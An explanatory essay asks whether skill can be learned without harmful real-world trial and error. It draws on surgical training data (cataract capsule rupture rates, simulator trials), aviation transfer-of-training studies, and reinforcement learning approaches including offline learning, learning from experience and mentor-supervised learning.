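# Can competence be acquired without harmful real-world trial and error?

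## What is being asked, and the concepts needed to answer it

Trial and error is a way of learning in which the learner acts, observes the result and adjusts the next attempt. People and machines both learn this way, and some of their errors injure people or cause irreparable damage. Teachers and engineers try to reduce this harm by building simulators, meaning any stand-in for the real task in which mistakes hurt no one, such as a plastic eye or a cockpit on the ground. They also have learners study records of what others did and what happened as a result, and they supervise learners who have to practice on the real task. Surgery, aviation, robotics and the training of AI agents all use some mixture of these methods, but specialists in these fields don't know exactly how much harmful error the mixture can replace.

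### Who pays for a learning curve

Cataract surgery is a good example of the harm that can occur while surgeons learn, because UK hospitals record it. The surgeon breaks up the clouded lens of the eye with ultrasound, removes the pieces and puts an artificial lens into the thin capsule that held the old one. Surgeons most often record a rupture of the back of that capsule as a complication, and it can lead to further surgery, infection and loss of vision. In *The Royal College of Ophthalmologists' National Ophthalmology Database study of cataract surgery*, Donachie, Ferris and colleagues cite earlier work that reported this rupture in 5.1% of operations by surgeons in their first two years of specialist training and 1.9% of operations by consultants, the senior specialists.

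The operation has since become safer whoever performs it, but a beginner still ruptures the capsule about three times as often as a consultant. Sim, Donachie and colleagues (2024), in a later report under the same title, analysed 961,208 operations from 2016 to 2022. The least experienced trainees ruptured the capsule in 2.61% of their operations and consultants in 0.77%. The rate for all surgeons has since fallen to 0.69%, according to the Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *Latest audit figures show improved outcomes of cataract procedures* (2025).

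The patient being operated on bears that extra risk, while the benefit goes mostly to later patients, who get a more practised surgeon. For an 80-year-old woman with diabetes and no other eye disease, Sim and colleagues' statistical model estimates a 0.77% risk of capsule rupture if a consultant operates and 2.82% if a junior trainee does, or about one additional rupture for every 49 such operations. Across the whole audit, junior trainees performed 23,600 operations and ruptured 615 capsules. At the consultants' rate, they would have ruptured about 180. If anything, this comparison understates the difference, since trainees tend to get the easier eyes.

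The risk falls with practice. Bai, Yao and Wang (2020), in *Clinical Investigation into Posterior Capsule Rupture in Phacoemulsification Operations*, followed six trainees in Qingdao, China, through their first 200 operations each. Ruptures occurred in 4.5% of the first hundred and 2.0% of the second. (The article's methods section splits the 39 ruptures 24 to 15 instead of 27 to 12.) An experienced surgeon supervised every operation, and the hospital had picked simple cases. But Ferris, Donachie and colleagues, in another report from the UK database, point out that a small wrong movement, or too much ultrasound or suction, can injure the eye before the supervisor can intervene.

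### Three different questions

"Can people learn this without harmful mistakes?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for a yes to one may be irrelevant to the others.

- **No live practice.** Can someone become competent without a single live case, meaning a real operation, flight or task whose outcome affects somebody? A yes would require learners who perform to a competent standard the first time it counts.
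- **Live practice without harm.** Can someone practise on live cases and injure no one in the process?
- **Less harm than now.** Can training cause fewer injuries than it does today?

If a hospital buys a simulator and its trainees then rupture fewer lens capsules in cataract surgery, it has evidence only that simulation can reduce the harm done during training. Its trainees still learned on patients, and some were still harmed.

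Testing whether live practice is harmless requires a baseline. Consultants also rupture capsules, so requiring a perfect record would hold trainees to a higher standard than their teachers meet. The reasonable standard is no more harm than a competent practitioner would have caused in the same cases. This is hard to establish for one person because the harms are rare. A surgeon whose true rupture rate is 2.61% has about a 27% chance of completing 50 operations without a rupture. A short record without ruptures is therefore weak evidence of harmless learning, which takes many cases to establish.

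We can also separate a live case into the learner's real action, the real outcome, and any harm in that outcome. Someone who studies a thousand recorded operations sees real outcomes, including harmful ones, without having taken any of the actions. A trainee whose supervisor catches a slipping instrument has taken a real action, but the supervisor prevents the harm. In a simulator, both the action and its outcome are imitations. Which of these elements learning requires is a separate question from how to avoid injuries, and a training method can provide one element without another.

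Harm comes in degrees. Rickels, Elhusseiny and colleagues (2025), in *Database evaluation of complication rates and visual outcomes of cataract surgery*, compared 35,558 operations by UK trainees with 77,131 by independent surgeons. The rupture rate was 3.87% for junior trainees and 1.3% for independent surgeons, yet four to twelve weeks later the average vision of trainees' patients was no worse. Day, Donachie and colleagues (2015), in the first report from the UK database, found serious loss of vision in 1.7% of trainees' cases and 1.5% of consultants', a difference that chance could explain, though they had usable measurements for only about half the eyes. A rupture thus usually leaves no lasting injury, but in Day and colleagues' data an eye with a rupture was about 42 times as likely to need surgery for a detached retina within three months. Whether trainees appear to do more harm than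 experienced surgeons can therefore depend on whether a study counts bad events or lasting injuries.

### Learning from nothing

All of these surgeons started with some relevant skill. The six in Qingdao had at least five years' experience of microsurgery and had already mastered several steps of the operation. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training computer programs, can start with no knowledge of the task and rely entirely on trial and error.

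A delivery cart has to cross a loading dock. The dock is a grid of squares, and the shortest route passes ten squares that lie along an unguarded drop. The square where the cart stands is its *situation*. In each situation it has four possible *actions*, which are forward, back, left, and right. Beside the drop, moving right takes the cart over the edge. After every action, the program steering the cart receives a *reward*, a number chosen by the designer. An ordinary move earns −1, so that short trips score better, and a fall earns −100 and ends the trip. The aim is a good *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here the policy can be a table with one entry per square.

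A standard method called Q-learning keeps a score for every action in every square, and all the scores can start at zero. After each move, the program shifts the score for that move part of the way, say half, towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus the best score in the cart's new square. Suppose the cart makes its first safe move forward beside the drop. The reward is −1 and the next square's scores are all still zero, so the score for "forward" falls to −0.5. The score for "right" is now higher, because the cart has never gone that way and its score is still zero. A program that always picks the highest score will therefore drive the cart off the dock sooner or later.

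The fall lowers the score for "right" to −50, and from then on the program avoids the edge at that square. It has learned nothing about the other nine squares, and must fall from each one to learn to avoid the edge there.

*Exploration* means trying actions to learn their results. Designers usually add more of it, for example by having the program choose an action at random in one move out of ten. With four actions to choose from, a cart beside the drop goes over the edge in one move out of forty, even when its table is already correct. If each trip includes ten moves beside the drop, the cart falls on about 22% of trips.

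A program with no prior knowledge has to explore because it has no grounds for ruling out any action, and one it has never tried might be the best. Q-learning is mathematically guaranteed to arrive at the best policy only if the program keeps trying every action in every situation. Later methods replace the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns about one square to similar squares and so needs fewer falls. A network that starts from nothing still needs some falls to generalise from. In a simulator, those falls use only computing time. On a real dock with people working below, this way of learning is unacceptable, and most of the alternatives give the program something to start from: a simulated dock, a record of other carts' trips, or a person with a hand on the brake.

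### Measuring what simulator practice is worth

Judging simulator practice requires measuring *transfer of training*, the effect of practice in one setting on performance in another, because a high simulator score proves little by itself. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide written for the US Air Force, notes that the effect can be negative when habits from the first task interfere with the second. The usual experiment compares a group that trains only on the real task with a group that also spends time in a simulator. Both groups train until they reach the same standard.

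The simplest summary is the percentage of real hours saved. Payne's objection to it is that it ignores how long the saving took to earn: a simulator that saves five flying hours after five hours of practice gets the same mark as one that needs fifty. The *transfer effectiveness ratio* puts that time in the denominator:

transfer effectiveness ratio = (real hours needed without the simulator − real hours needed with it) ÷ hours spent in the simulator

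The measure became well known through an experiment that H. Kingsley Povenmire and Stanley Roscoe ran at the University of Illinois in 1969 and published in the journal *Human Factors* in 1971. Beginners were learning to fly a light aircraft, the Piper Cherokee. Some trained entirely in the air, and others also spent 11 hours in one of two ground trainers, which their instructors could use as they liked. Eleven hours in the older trainer, the AN-T-18, saved 9 hours of flying, a ratio of about 0.8 (9 ÷ 11). Eleven hours in the newer GAT-1 saved 11 hours of flying, a ratio of 1.0.

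A ratio of 1.0 means that each hour on the ground saved an hour in the air, over the range that the experiment covered. This was not full replacement, since the students who used the GAT-1 still needed 34.5 hours of flying on average. Of the three questions above, the result addresses the one about reducing live practice and leaves open whether anyone could do without it.

Nor does the ratio stay constant as simulator time grows. Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, gave four groups different amounts of time in the GAT-1 and recorded the flying hours each needed to pass the final flight check:

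| Hours in trainer | Average flying hours to pass | Ratio over all trainer hours | Flying hours saved per hour added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Most of the saving in flying time came from the first three hours in the trainer, so a single ratio is of little use without the number of simulator hours behind it. The averages also cover only students who passed, which was 14 of 20 in the group with no trainer time and 10 of 17 in the group with 11 hours, so they leave out the people who found flying hardest. On a comparable measure, 11 hours in the same model of trainer saved 7.2 hours of flying, down from 11 three years earlier. Povenmire and Roscoe said chance could explain the drop, but they also suspected worn machines and instructors who had lost their enthusiasm. The ratio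 depends on the whole course, including the instructors, as well as on the trainer.

Povenmire and Roscoe used 1972 hourly costs for the aircraft, trainer and instructor to calculate that trainer time stopped paying for itself between the fourth and fifth hours. If a simulator is used because real practice injures people, a much lower ratio may be worth accepting. The ratio can't be used to decide this, because it gives every hour equal weight. In Qingdao, 27 of the 39 ruptures came in the first half of the trainees' operations. A simulator that replaced those early cases would prevent far more harm than one that replaced the same number of later cases, but both would have the same ratio.

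### The first live case and full competence

The transfer effectiveness ratio measures the time learners take to reach a fixed standard. Many studies instead put simulator-trained learners and others into a live case at the same point and compare how well they perform. A good result on the first live case shows a head start, but it does not show whether the learner will match experienced practitioners across the full range of cases they handle.

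*Synthetic Flight Training Revisited* (Williges, Roscoe and Williges, 1972) describes an experiment in which pilots who had practised in realistic trainers did better in the aircraft at first than pilots who had practised with a photographic mock-up of the cockpit. By the sixth trial in the air the advantage was negligible, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that realistic trainers produced better pilots in the end. For anyone concerned with harm, the early advantage is still a reason to spend money on realistic trainers, because beginners are most likely to hurt someone in their first few attempts.

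Full competence takes much longer to reach than a good first case. In Rickels and colleagues' data, most surgeons came close to the average rupture rate only after about 150 operations. Competence also includes handling rare emergencies, which careful supervision can keep trainees from practising. Williges and colleagues note that pilots can practise emergencies on the ground that would be too dangerous to stage in the air. The Qingdao trainees had no such rehearsal in the operating theatre. Whenever a capsule ruptured, the supervisor took over and finished the operation. This may be why the patients' vision turned out as well as it did, but it also meant that a trainee could complete 200 operations with little or no practice at managing a rupture. Bai and colleagues concluded that trainees at that stage could not be confident of managing one.

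## Four answers and the points on which they part

In Qingdao, an experienced surgeon stood by at every operation and took over when a capsule ruptured. Many medical teachers would have sent the trainees to a simulator first. Some machine-learning researchers want to train programs on records of what people did, so that the programs don't experiment on anyone. Others doubt that any substitute can match acting and seeing what really happens. Most people who hold one of these four positions concede something to the other three.

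### Rehearse before the first real case

Keyhole surgery gave surgeons a strong reason to want to practise outside the operating room. After 1989 they increasingly removed gallbladders through small cuts, using long instruments and a camera. They had to learn to move their hands while watching a screen. Complications were more common than before, especially in a surgeon's early cases. In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues (2002) attributed these complications to poor training in the new hand skills. They hoped surgeons could "train out" the learning curve on a simulator before operating on patients.

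Hand skills improve with repetition, which doesn't require a patient. On a simulator, a trainee can make as many attempts as necessary, get a score for each, and take up little of a senior surgeon's time. Teachers can therefore use *proficiency-based training*, in which practice ends when the trainee reaches a set standard instead of after a set time. Seymour and colleagues based their standard on the scores of four experienced surgeons. Trainees who met it made about a sixth as many errors in a real gallbladder operation as trainees who had not used the simulator.

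Ziv, Wolpe and colleagues made a moral argument for the same policy in *Simulation-based medical education* (2003). Doctors owe every patient the best care they can give, yet they also need patients to learn on. Ziv and colleagues write that patients are "not commodities to be used as conveniences of training". A simulator removes part of the excuse for exposing a patient to a beginner's errors, so they consider it an ethical imperative to use one wherever feasible.

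The analysis covers standards of care, the management of errors, patients' autonomy and social justice. Autonomy is at issue because a patient may have given only implied consent to a beginner practising on them. The concern about justice is that most novices in the United States train at academic medical centres, where many of the patients are poor people from inner cities. Those patients bear more than their share of the risk, while the surgeons trained there go on to treat everyone.

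Another advantage of simulation is that teachers can leave errors uncorrected. In an operating theatre, a senior doctor has to correct a dangerous error at once, so the trainee never sees how it would have developed. In a simulator, the trainee can watch the error get worse and practise dealing with the result.

Some advocates want to make simulation compulsory. The *Global consensus statement on simulation-based practice in healthcare* calls on policymakers to mandate it and to specify where it may replace clinical experience and where it may only add to it. *Shaping the future of healthcare* endorses the motto "never the first time on the patient" and calls forgoing simulation where it is possible unsafe and therefore unethical.

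The motto cannot be followed literally, because every clinician still has a first patient. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge at the outset that training must eventually involve live patients. Seymour and colleagues call simulators one part of a surgeon's training, which must also cover recognising anatomy, making decisions and changing plans. A senior surgeon attended every operation in their trial, ready to take over if necessary.

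The moral argument also depends on whether simulator practice makes later patients safer. If it doesn't, those patients bear the same risk as before and the trainees have lost the time. Ziv and colleagues themselves name the lack of rigorous proof as one reason medicine adopted simulators later than aviation did.

Robots raise fewer questions of consent, and engineers value simulation for its speed as well as its safety. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robots will follow the path of language models. Engineers will first train them to imitate a very large number of demonstrations, then improve them by reinforcement learning in simulation. To make the simulated practice useful, Vedder wants engineers to go from the real world to a simulator and back.

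### Learn from what others have already done

Reinforcement learning normally alternates between acting and updating the policy. In a hospital, that would mean treating patients according to a half-trained program. Levine, Kumar and colleagues rule this out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and would instead use the treatment histories of past patients. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed record of past actions and results, without taking new actions. Each entry in the record contains a situation, the action someone took, the reward that followed and the next situation.

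This differs from copying because the program also uses the results. The program steering the delivery cart on the loading dock could apply Q-learning to a log of other carts' trips much as it would to its own. If another cart drove off the edge at a certain square, the program can lower the score for that move from the log alone.

The program can find a better route than any in the log. Suppose two carts made trips of 20 moves each, and their routes crossed at one square. The first cart reached that square in 5 moves and needed 15 more to finish, while the second reached it in 15 and needed 5 more. Q-learning values a move partly by the best score in the next square, whichever trip that score came from. The program can therefore join the two 5-move parts into a 10-move trip that neither cart made.

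Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. It could probably learn to make a soup with onions and carrots from the records of those two soups alone.

Their larger hope comes from the rest of machine learning. Image and speech recognition improved as engineers trained programs on more recorded data, with comparatively little use of simulators. Levine and colleagues therefore see the popularity of simulators in robotics as a sign of how weak offline methods still are. If robots could learn well from existing data, they argue, engineers would often not need to build a detailed simulator by hand.

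Learning from records appeals to anyone concerned about harm because the recorded errors have already happened and done their damage. A new learner can use them without injuring anyone else.

With this method, a program can learn only about things somebody tried. Levine and colleagues state that exploration is outside the method's scope. They assume the record has good *coverage*, meaning it contains the situations a good policy would meet and the actions it would take, and they knew of no useful condition that would guarantee a near-optimal result. If no cart ever fell in the loading dock's log, the score for driving off the edge would stay at zero, higher than the score for any safe move.

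### Learn from what really happens

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems have nearly exhausted what they can learn from human data. They want systems to learn mainly from experience, meaning data that a system generates by interacting with its environment.

Silver and Sutton say that a system that imitates people can become about as competent as people, but that new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from the record it learns from. Having experts grade the system's ideas in advance doesn't solve this, because an expert may reject a good idea without seeing its value. Similarly, someone who has eaten a cake can judge it better than someone who has only read the recipe. Silver and Sutton call a reward *grounded* when it measures an effect of the action, as the eater's report does. A grounded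 reward for a tutoring program might be the student's exam results, and one for a health assistant might combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity.

Silver and Sutton also argue that a system trained on human reasoning inherits the mistakes in that reasoning. A program trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and observing the results. Silver and Sutton expect a system that never does this to remain an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

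Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more through trial and error in a formal proof system, in which software checks every step. It then became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that a program's own attempts can take it beyond the human proofs it started from. But a failed proof hurts nobody, so AlphaProof is an example of learning through harmless trial and error.

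Silver and Sutton accept that earlier programs mastered chess, Go and many video games in simulation. But those tasks have clear measures of success, and in their view the same methods never carried over to open-ended problems with many ill-defined goals. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) connects their position with roboticist Rodney Brooks's saying that "the world is its own best model", meaning that the world itself contains the most detailed and current information about it, and any model leaves some of that out.

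Real outcomes can be hard to interpret, however. Silver and Sutton say there will be no shortage of grounded signals, such as profit, error rates and energy consumption. *Echo* (2026), by contrast, argues that AI agents already at work in settings such as digital workspaces get no automatic signal of whether each action's effect is what the user wanted.

Silver and Sutton also allow for other ways of learning. AlphaProof began with a record of human proofs. The future agents they describe would plan with a *world model*, an internal simulator that predicts the results of actions, and would correct it as real results came in. Users' feedback would adjust the reward. Silver and Sutton concede that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent acts alone for long periods. They reply that an agent could notice people's concern and change course, so that trial and error would gradually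 correct a badly chosen reward. That reassurance applies only to errors that leave time for another attempt.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied a related argument to ordinary jobs in a 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, hearing the result and adjusting. Patel asked the reader to imagine instead that each student gets one attempt, and that the teacher then writes notes on what went wrong and gives them to the next student, who has never played. No amount of written advice would produce a saxophonist this way. Patel thought language models were in the position of those students because, unlike human employees, they didn't improve with practice on the job. He argued that people are valuable at work largely because they build up context and learn from their own failures.

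Patel has since become more optimistic about the pace of progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) draws a different lesson from the same advance. Lee's explanation is the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in reality. In mathematics the gap is tiny, because a proof that passes a software check in training is likely to satisfy mathematicians too. Programming languages also have exact rules, so a model that learns to write working code in a practice environment can usually do it elsewhere.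 Lee argues that AI will transform most other professions more slowly, because they depend on dealing with people, whom nobody knows how to simulate well.

The idea comes from robotics. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. Using a hammer is harder to simulate, because small errors in the forces between hand and hammer can produce a technique that fails in reality. Brian Machado, who runs a robotics company, explained the difference to Lee's colleague: "the floor doesn't do anything". A rope or a half-full wine glass moves when a robot touches it, and Lee says engineers can't yet simulate such objects accurately enough for training.

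Lee illustrates the hammering problem with a 2017 clip in which a program that learned purely by trial and error holds a hammer awkwardly. The illustration is weaker than the explanation because the hand is simulated, so the clip can't show a skill failing to transfer to reality. The program that had also learned from human demonstrations held the hammer better, which suggests that records can make simulator practice more useful.

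Lee doesn't conclude that robots must learn from harmful mistakes. Where simulation fails, companies can pay people to perform the task or to operate a robot remotely, and train robots on the recordings. They can also put an imperfect robot to work and let it improve by trial and error. Both approaches are slower and more expensive than simulation.

### Act for real with someone ready to step in

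An *irreversible error* is a mistake that no later good conduct can make up for, such as a self-driving car's fatal crash. Most mathematical theories of learning assume that such errors can't happen. They may, for instance, return the learner to the start after each attempt, as in a game.

Without such an assumption, trial and error can fail even in a very simple case. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe an agent with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't undo a wrong choice.

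Plaut and colleagues propose giving the agent a *mentor*, a supervisor whom the agent can ask for help or who can take over. When the agent meets an unfamiliar situation, it asks, and the mentor shows it what to do. In a situation similar to one it has asked about before, it reuses the answer and acts alone. For example, a cart that had asked for help at one square beside the drop could apply the answer to the other nine. This assumes that advice for one situation is nearly right for similar ones and becomes less reliable the more they differ. Under this and other assumptions, they proved that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while the agent asks less and less often.

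In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue that training entirely in a laboratory, where the agent can recover from any mistake, is not enough. They say that a sufficiently general agent will eventually encounter something it never met there, and that AI models often behave unpredictably when this happens. They want a human doctor to supervise AI doctors, and a human driver to be ready to take the wheel of an automated car.

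Surgeons have trained each other in roughly this way since the late nineteenth century, when William Halsted organised surgical training at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Under *graded responsibility*, trainees take on more of the operation as senior surgeons gain confidence in their ability. Trainees work on real tissue and make real decisions, so there is little doubt that the skill will apply to real patients. The senior surgeon can also choose cases that suit the trainee, as the Qingdao hospital did when it picked simple ones.

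*Body donor reperfusion and re-ventilation in medical training* points to the limitations of the traditional approach, commonly summarized as "see one, do one, teach one." *Supporting transitions in medical career pathways* says that unstructured clinical experience, which the physician William Osler advocated in 1903, turned out to be an ineffective way of teaching. The paper recommends using simulation both before and alongside clinical work.

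Surgical supervision also differs from what Plaut and colleagues propose. Their agent asks before it acts, so it has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. A surgical trainee can ask too, but the supervisor often steps in only after seeing something go wrong, which in cataract surgery may be too late.

Both arrangements require a mentor who already knows how to avoid disaster, and somebody had to learn that first. Plaut and colleagues measure their agent against the mentor, so they don't guarantee that it will do any better than the mentor. Silver and Sutton would see this as the limit they want to overcome. The mentor's performance isn't always the limit, though. Plaut and colleagues cite 2019 work by Vanessa Kosoy in which the learner can eventually do as well as possible, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one. That result applies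 only when the number of possible situations is finite.

Plaut and colleagues also see a possible role for learning from records. Their agent starts with no knowledge, but they suggest that future versions could start with an existing set of data.

### The four disputed points

Everyone discussed above accepts that some skills carry over from a simulator to the real task. They disagree about which skills do, and whether better simulators will change this. Seymour and colleagues had evidence that skill carried over for one part of one operation. Lee expects poor results wherever a task involves objects that are hard to simulate, or other people. Vedder is betting that robots can acquire much of their skill in simulation anyway.

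Whether records can replace action depends partly on the learner's goal. A hospital that wants all its patients treated as well as its best doctors treat theirs may already have most of the information it needs, whereas a company looking for a new drug doesn't. Even where the information exists, studying it may not produce the skill. Before operating, both groups in Seymour and colleagues' trial watched a video on good technique and took a test on recognising errors, yet the group without simulator practice still made far more errors. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) proposes a compromise in which AI agents start from expert demonstrations but also try their own actions and learn from what happens next, even when nobody scores the result.

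The four answers also differ on whether supervision can make real action harmless. Silver and Sutton rely largely on noticing and correcting problems, which works if harm builds up slowly. Plaut and colleagues want the agent to get help before it does anything dangerous. But they also proved that, without further assumptions about the mentor's policy, an agent must either keep asking for help constantly or, in the worst case, be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. A surgeon's supervisor also has to react in time.

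The last dispute is over whether learning from errors requires *consequential feedback*, meaning information from a real outcome that matters to someone. A penalty of −100 changes a program's score by the same amount whether its cart falls off a real dock or a simulated one. The program can learn more from a real fall only if the designers left something out of the simulation. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a learner needs outside feedback to tell good results from bad, but not a physical environment.

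People may learn differently when the risk is real. A trainee who knows that a patient could lose an eye may concentrate harder, or may be too frightened to learn much. Supporters of simulation believe that a realistic enough scenario can make learners feel the risk without creating it. Sometimes, though, the necessary information comes only from actual harm. One of Silver and Sutton's examples is an assistant that improves its medication advice by asking users how much their head still hurts. It can discover that a remedy doesn't work only if somebody takes it and stays in pain.

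## Surgeons: simulator practice compared with training on patients

Surgery has some of the best evidence on practising before the first live case, because hospitals can randomly assign trainees to a simulator and then observe how all the trainees operate. In almost all of these trials, both groups also keep training on patients as usual, so the trials compare simulators plus patients with patients alone. They can show that simulators make training safer or shorter, but not that anyone could become a competent surgeon without live cases. A few small trials temporarily replaced patients with a simulator, and their results support simulators less strongly.

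### The first few operations

Seymour and colleagues' gallbladder trial involved 16 surgical residents at Yale, who all continued their normal training. The eight who also practised on a simulator averaged 1.19 errors in the real operation, and the other eight averaged 7.38.

The simulator's screen showed a sphere in a box, which looked nothing like a patient. The trainee had to hold the sphere in position with one instrument and touch it with an electrosurgical hook. Trainees finished when they matched the experienced surgeons' scores with both hands, twice in a row. This took three to eight sessions of about an hour each.

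Each resident then separated a gallbladder from the liver. Two surgeons who didn't know which residents had used the simulator watched the videos and noted which of eight kinds of error occurred in each minute. Residents without simulator practice injured the gallbladder five times and burned the wrong tissue five times, while the simulator group did each once.

However, many of the errors were harmless. One kind was a minute without progress, and it accounts for almost a third of the difference between the groups. Scoring began only after the team had found and cut the gallbladder's duct and artery, so the trial didn't test that step. One author supervised every simulator session and pointed out the trainees' errors, so the result reflects the coaching as well as the simulator.

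Larsen, Soerensen and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of virtual reality training on laparoscopic surgery*, recruited 24 junior gynaecologists in Denmark and assigned some of them to practise a whole operation, the removal of a fallopian tube, on a simulator until they reached a set standard. Both groups then did a real keyhole operation, and two observers rated their technique without knowing who had trained on the simulator. The 11 simulator trainees had a median score of 33 points, typical of someone who has done 20 to 50 keyhole procedures. The 10 others had a median of 23, typical of someone who has done fewer than five. The simulator group also took half as long, 12 minutes compared with 24.

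The score measures technique in one short procedure, so it doesn't show that the simulator replaced 20 to 50 operations. A surgeon who has done 50 has also dealt with 50 different patients. According to HospiMedica's *Virtual Reality Simulators Improve Surgical Skills*, Larsen and colleagues stressed that surgery also takes communication, teamwork and decision-making, and that simulators should only supplement real operations.

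Nair, Ahiwalay and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of simulation-based training for manual small incision cataract surgery*, compared ten trainees in India who took a six-day course, mostly on a simulator, with nine who had their hospitals' usual training. In this surgery, the surgeon cuts a small tunnel in the white of the eye and removes the clouded lens through it. Over their first 20 tunnels in patients, the simulator group made an average of 9.25 errors and the others 17.56, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference in major errors was clearer, with averages of 4.86 and 10.09.

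The two groups weren't well matched, though. The simulator trainees had already led an average of 16 of these operations, compared with 7 for the others. They also completed their 20 tunnels in 25 days instead of 51, so they had less time between operations to forget what they had learned. Some of the authors worked for the simulator's manufacturer.

### Fewer complications, but not clearly fewer operations

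An error on a video is only a rough sign of harm. In *Effect of Simulation-based Training on Surgical Proficiency and Patient Outcomes*, Aydın, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) also counted complications. Their trial, SIMULATE, recruited 94 urology trainees in several countries to learn ureterorenoscopy. In this procedure, the surgeon passes a thin telescope through the bladder and up the ureter, the narrow tube that leads to the kidney, often to remove a stone. None of the trainees had done it more than ten times. Some received simulator training, and the rest trained only in the operating room. The researchers followed each trainee for 25 procedures or 18 months.

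Trainees counted as proficient after three consecutive operations scoring at least 28 on a standard scale of surgical technique. Among those who reached this standard, the simulator group needed a median of eight operations and the other group needed nine. The *hazard ratio*, which compares how quickly the two groups reached the standard, was 1.41 in the simulator group's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 2.75. The simulator group might therefore have reached the standard at nearly three times the other group's rate, or somewhat more slowly.

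The difference in complications was much clearer. Across 1,140 operations, the simulator group had 15 complications and the other group had 37. The simulator group had 3 injuries to the ureter, compared with 9 in the other group.

Simulator practice therefore seems to have made the trainees' operations safer without clearly reducing the number they needed. The transfer effectiveness ratio would not capture most of that benefit, because it measures only the practice saved.

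Only 65 of SIMULATE's 94 recruits went on to operate in the trial, and losing that many people can make randomly assigned groups differ. One careless trainee could also cause several of the complications. Aydın and colleagues conclude that simulator trainees needed fewer operations to master the flexible telescope, which is harder to use, but the confidence interval (0.39 to 2.02) includes differences in either direction.

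In *Intense Simulation-Based Surgical Education for Manual Small-Incision Cataract Surgery*, Dean, Gichuhi and colleagues found a larger effect where trainees rarely operate. They note that the median trainee eye doctor in sub-Saharan Africa performs no cataract operations in the first two years. Their trial, OLIMPICS, enrolled 50 trainees from Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Zimbabwe, none of whom had led a complete operation of this kind. Half took a five-day course on artificial eyes in Cape Town, and the other half had to wait a year for the same course.

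During that year, the trainees' live operations went as follows:

| | Took the course | Waiting for the course |
|---|---|---|
| Operations led, per trainee | 21.5 | 8.5 |
| Operations with a ruptured capsule | 42 of 537 (7.8%) | 54 of 203 (26.6%) |
| Ruptures per trainee | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Good vision the next day | 138 of 375 (36.8%) | 30 of 117 (25.6%) |
| Poor vision the next day | 38 of 375 (10.1%) | 15 of 117 (12.8%) |

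Trainees who had taken the course had a rupture rate about 70% lower. But they operated 2.5 times as often, so each ruptured only about a quarter fewer capsules. This was a large improvement for patients in the region, since 537 people had surgery instead of 203, with fewer ruptures in total.

Part of the lower rate may come from practice on patients, because a trainee's twentieth operation usually goes better than their fifth, but that can't easily explain the whole difference. Even if all 42 ruptures had happened during the course group's first 8.5 operations per trainee, the average number in the other group, the rate over those operations would have been about 20%, still below 26.6%.

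More seriously, the trainees knew which group they were in and reported their own results in a summary at the end of the year. They had vision measurements for only two-thirds of the operations, and chance could explain the differences in vision. Recordings of live operations after a year are better evidence. In these, trainees who had taken the course scored 62.3 out of 95 for technique, compared with 45.0 for the others.

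### Results outside the trials

A trial with a few dozen trainees has too few operations to measure rare complications well. Ferris and colleagues had data on far more operations because they used the UK cataract database to study 265 trainees in their first two years. In hospitals where trainees had a virtual reality simulator, their rupture rate fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, compared with a fall from 2.9% to 2.8% in hospitals without one.

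The fall of 1.6 percentage points would mean one fewer rupture for about every 62 operations. But the hospitals that got simulators started with a much higher rate than the others and only caught up with them. By the end, the two groups differed by 0.2 points.

This result has at least two possible explanations. The simulators may have solved a problem that was less severe at the other hospitals. Or the rates may have been unusually high at the start and would have come down anyway, perhaps because hospitals with a poor record also supervised trainees more closely. Ferris and colleagues didn't assign the simulators to hospitals at random, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right.

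*Impact of extended reality (XR) simulation on ophthalmology training outcomes* (Jiang, Ge and Ke, 2026) reviews 32 studies of virtual and augmented reality in eye-surgery training, including the UK audit. It reports pooled results as odds ratios. The odds of a rupture are the number of operations with a rupture divided by the number without, and an odds ratio below 1 means the odds were lower with simulator training.

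The odds ratio for capsule rupture was 0.63 (confidence interval 0.49 to 0.81). A hospital whose trainees ruptured 4% of capsules could expect them to rupture about 2.6% with simulator training. The odds ratio was 0.72 for all complications during surgery and 0.61 for vitreous loss, in which the gel behind the lens escapes, though the confidence interval for vitreous loss (0.32 to 1.17) included the possibility of no benefit.

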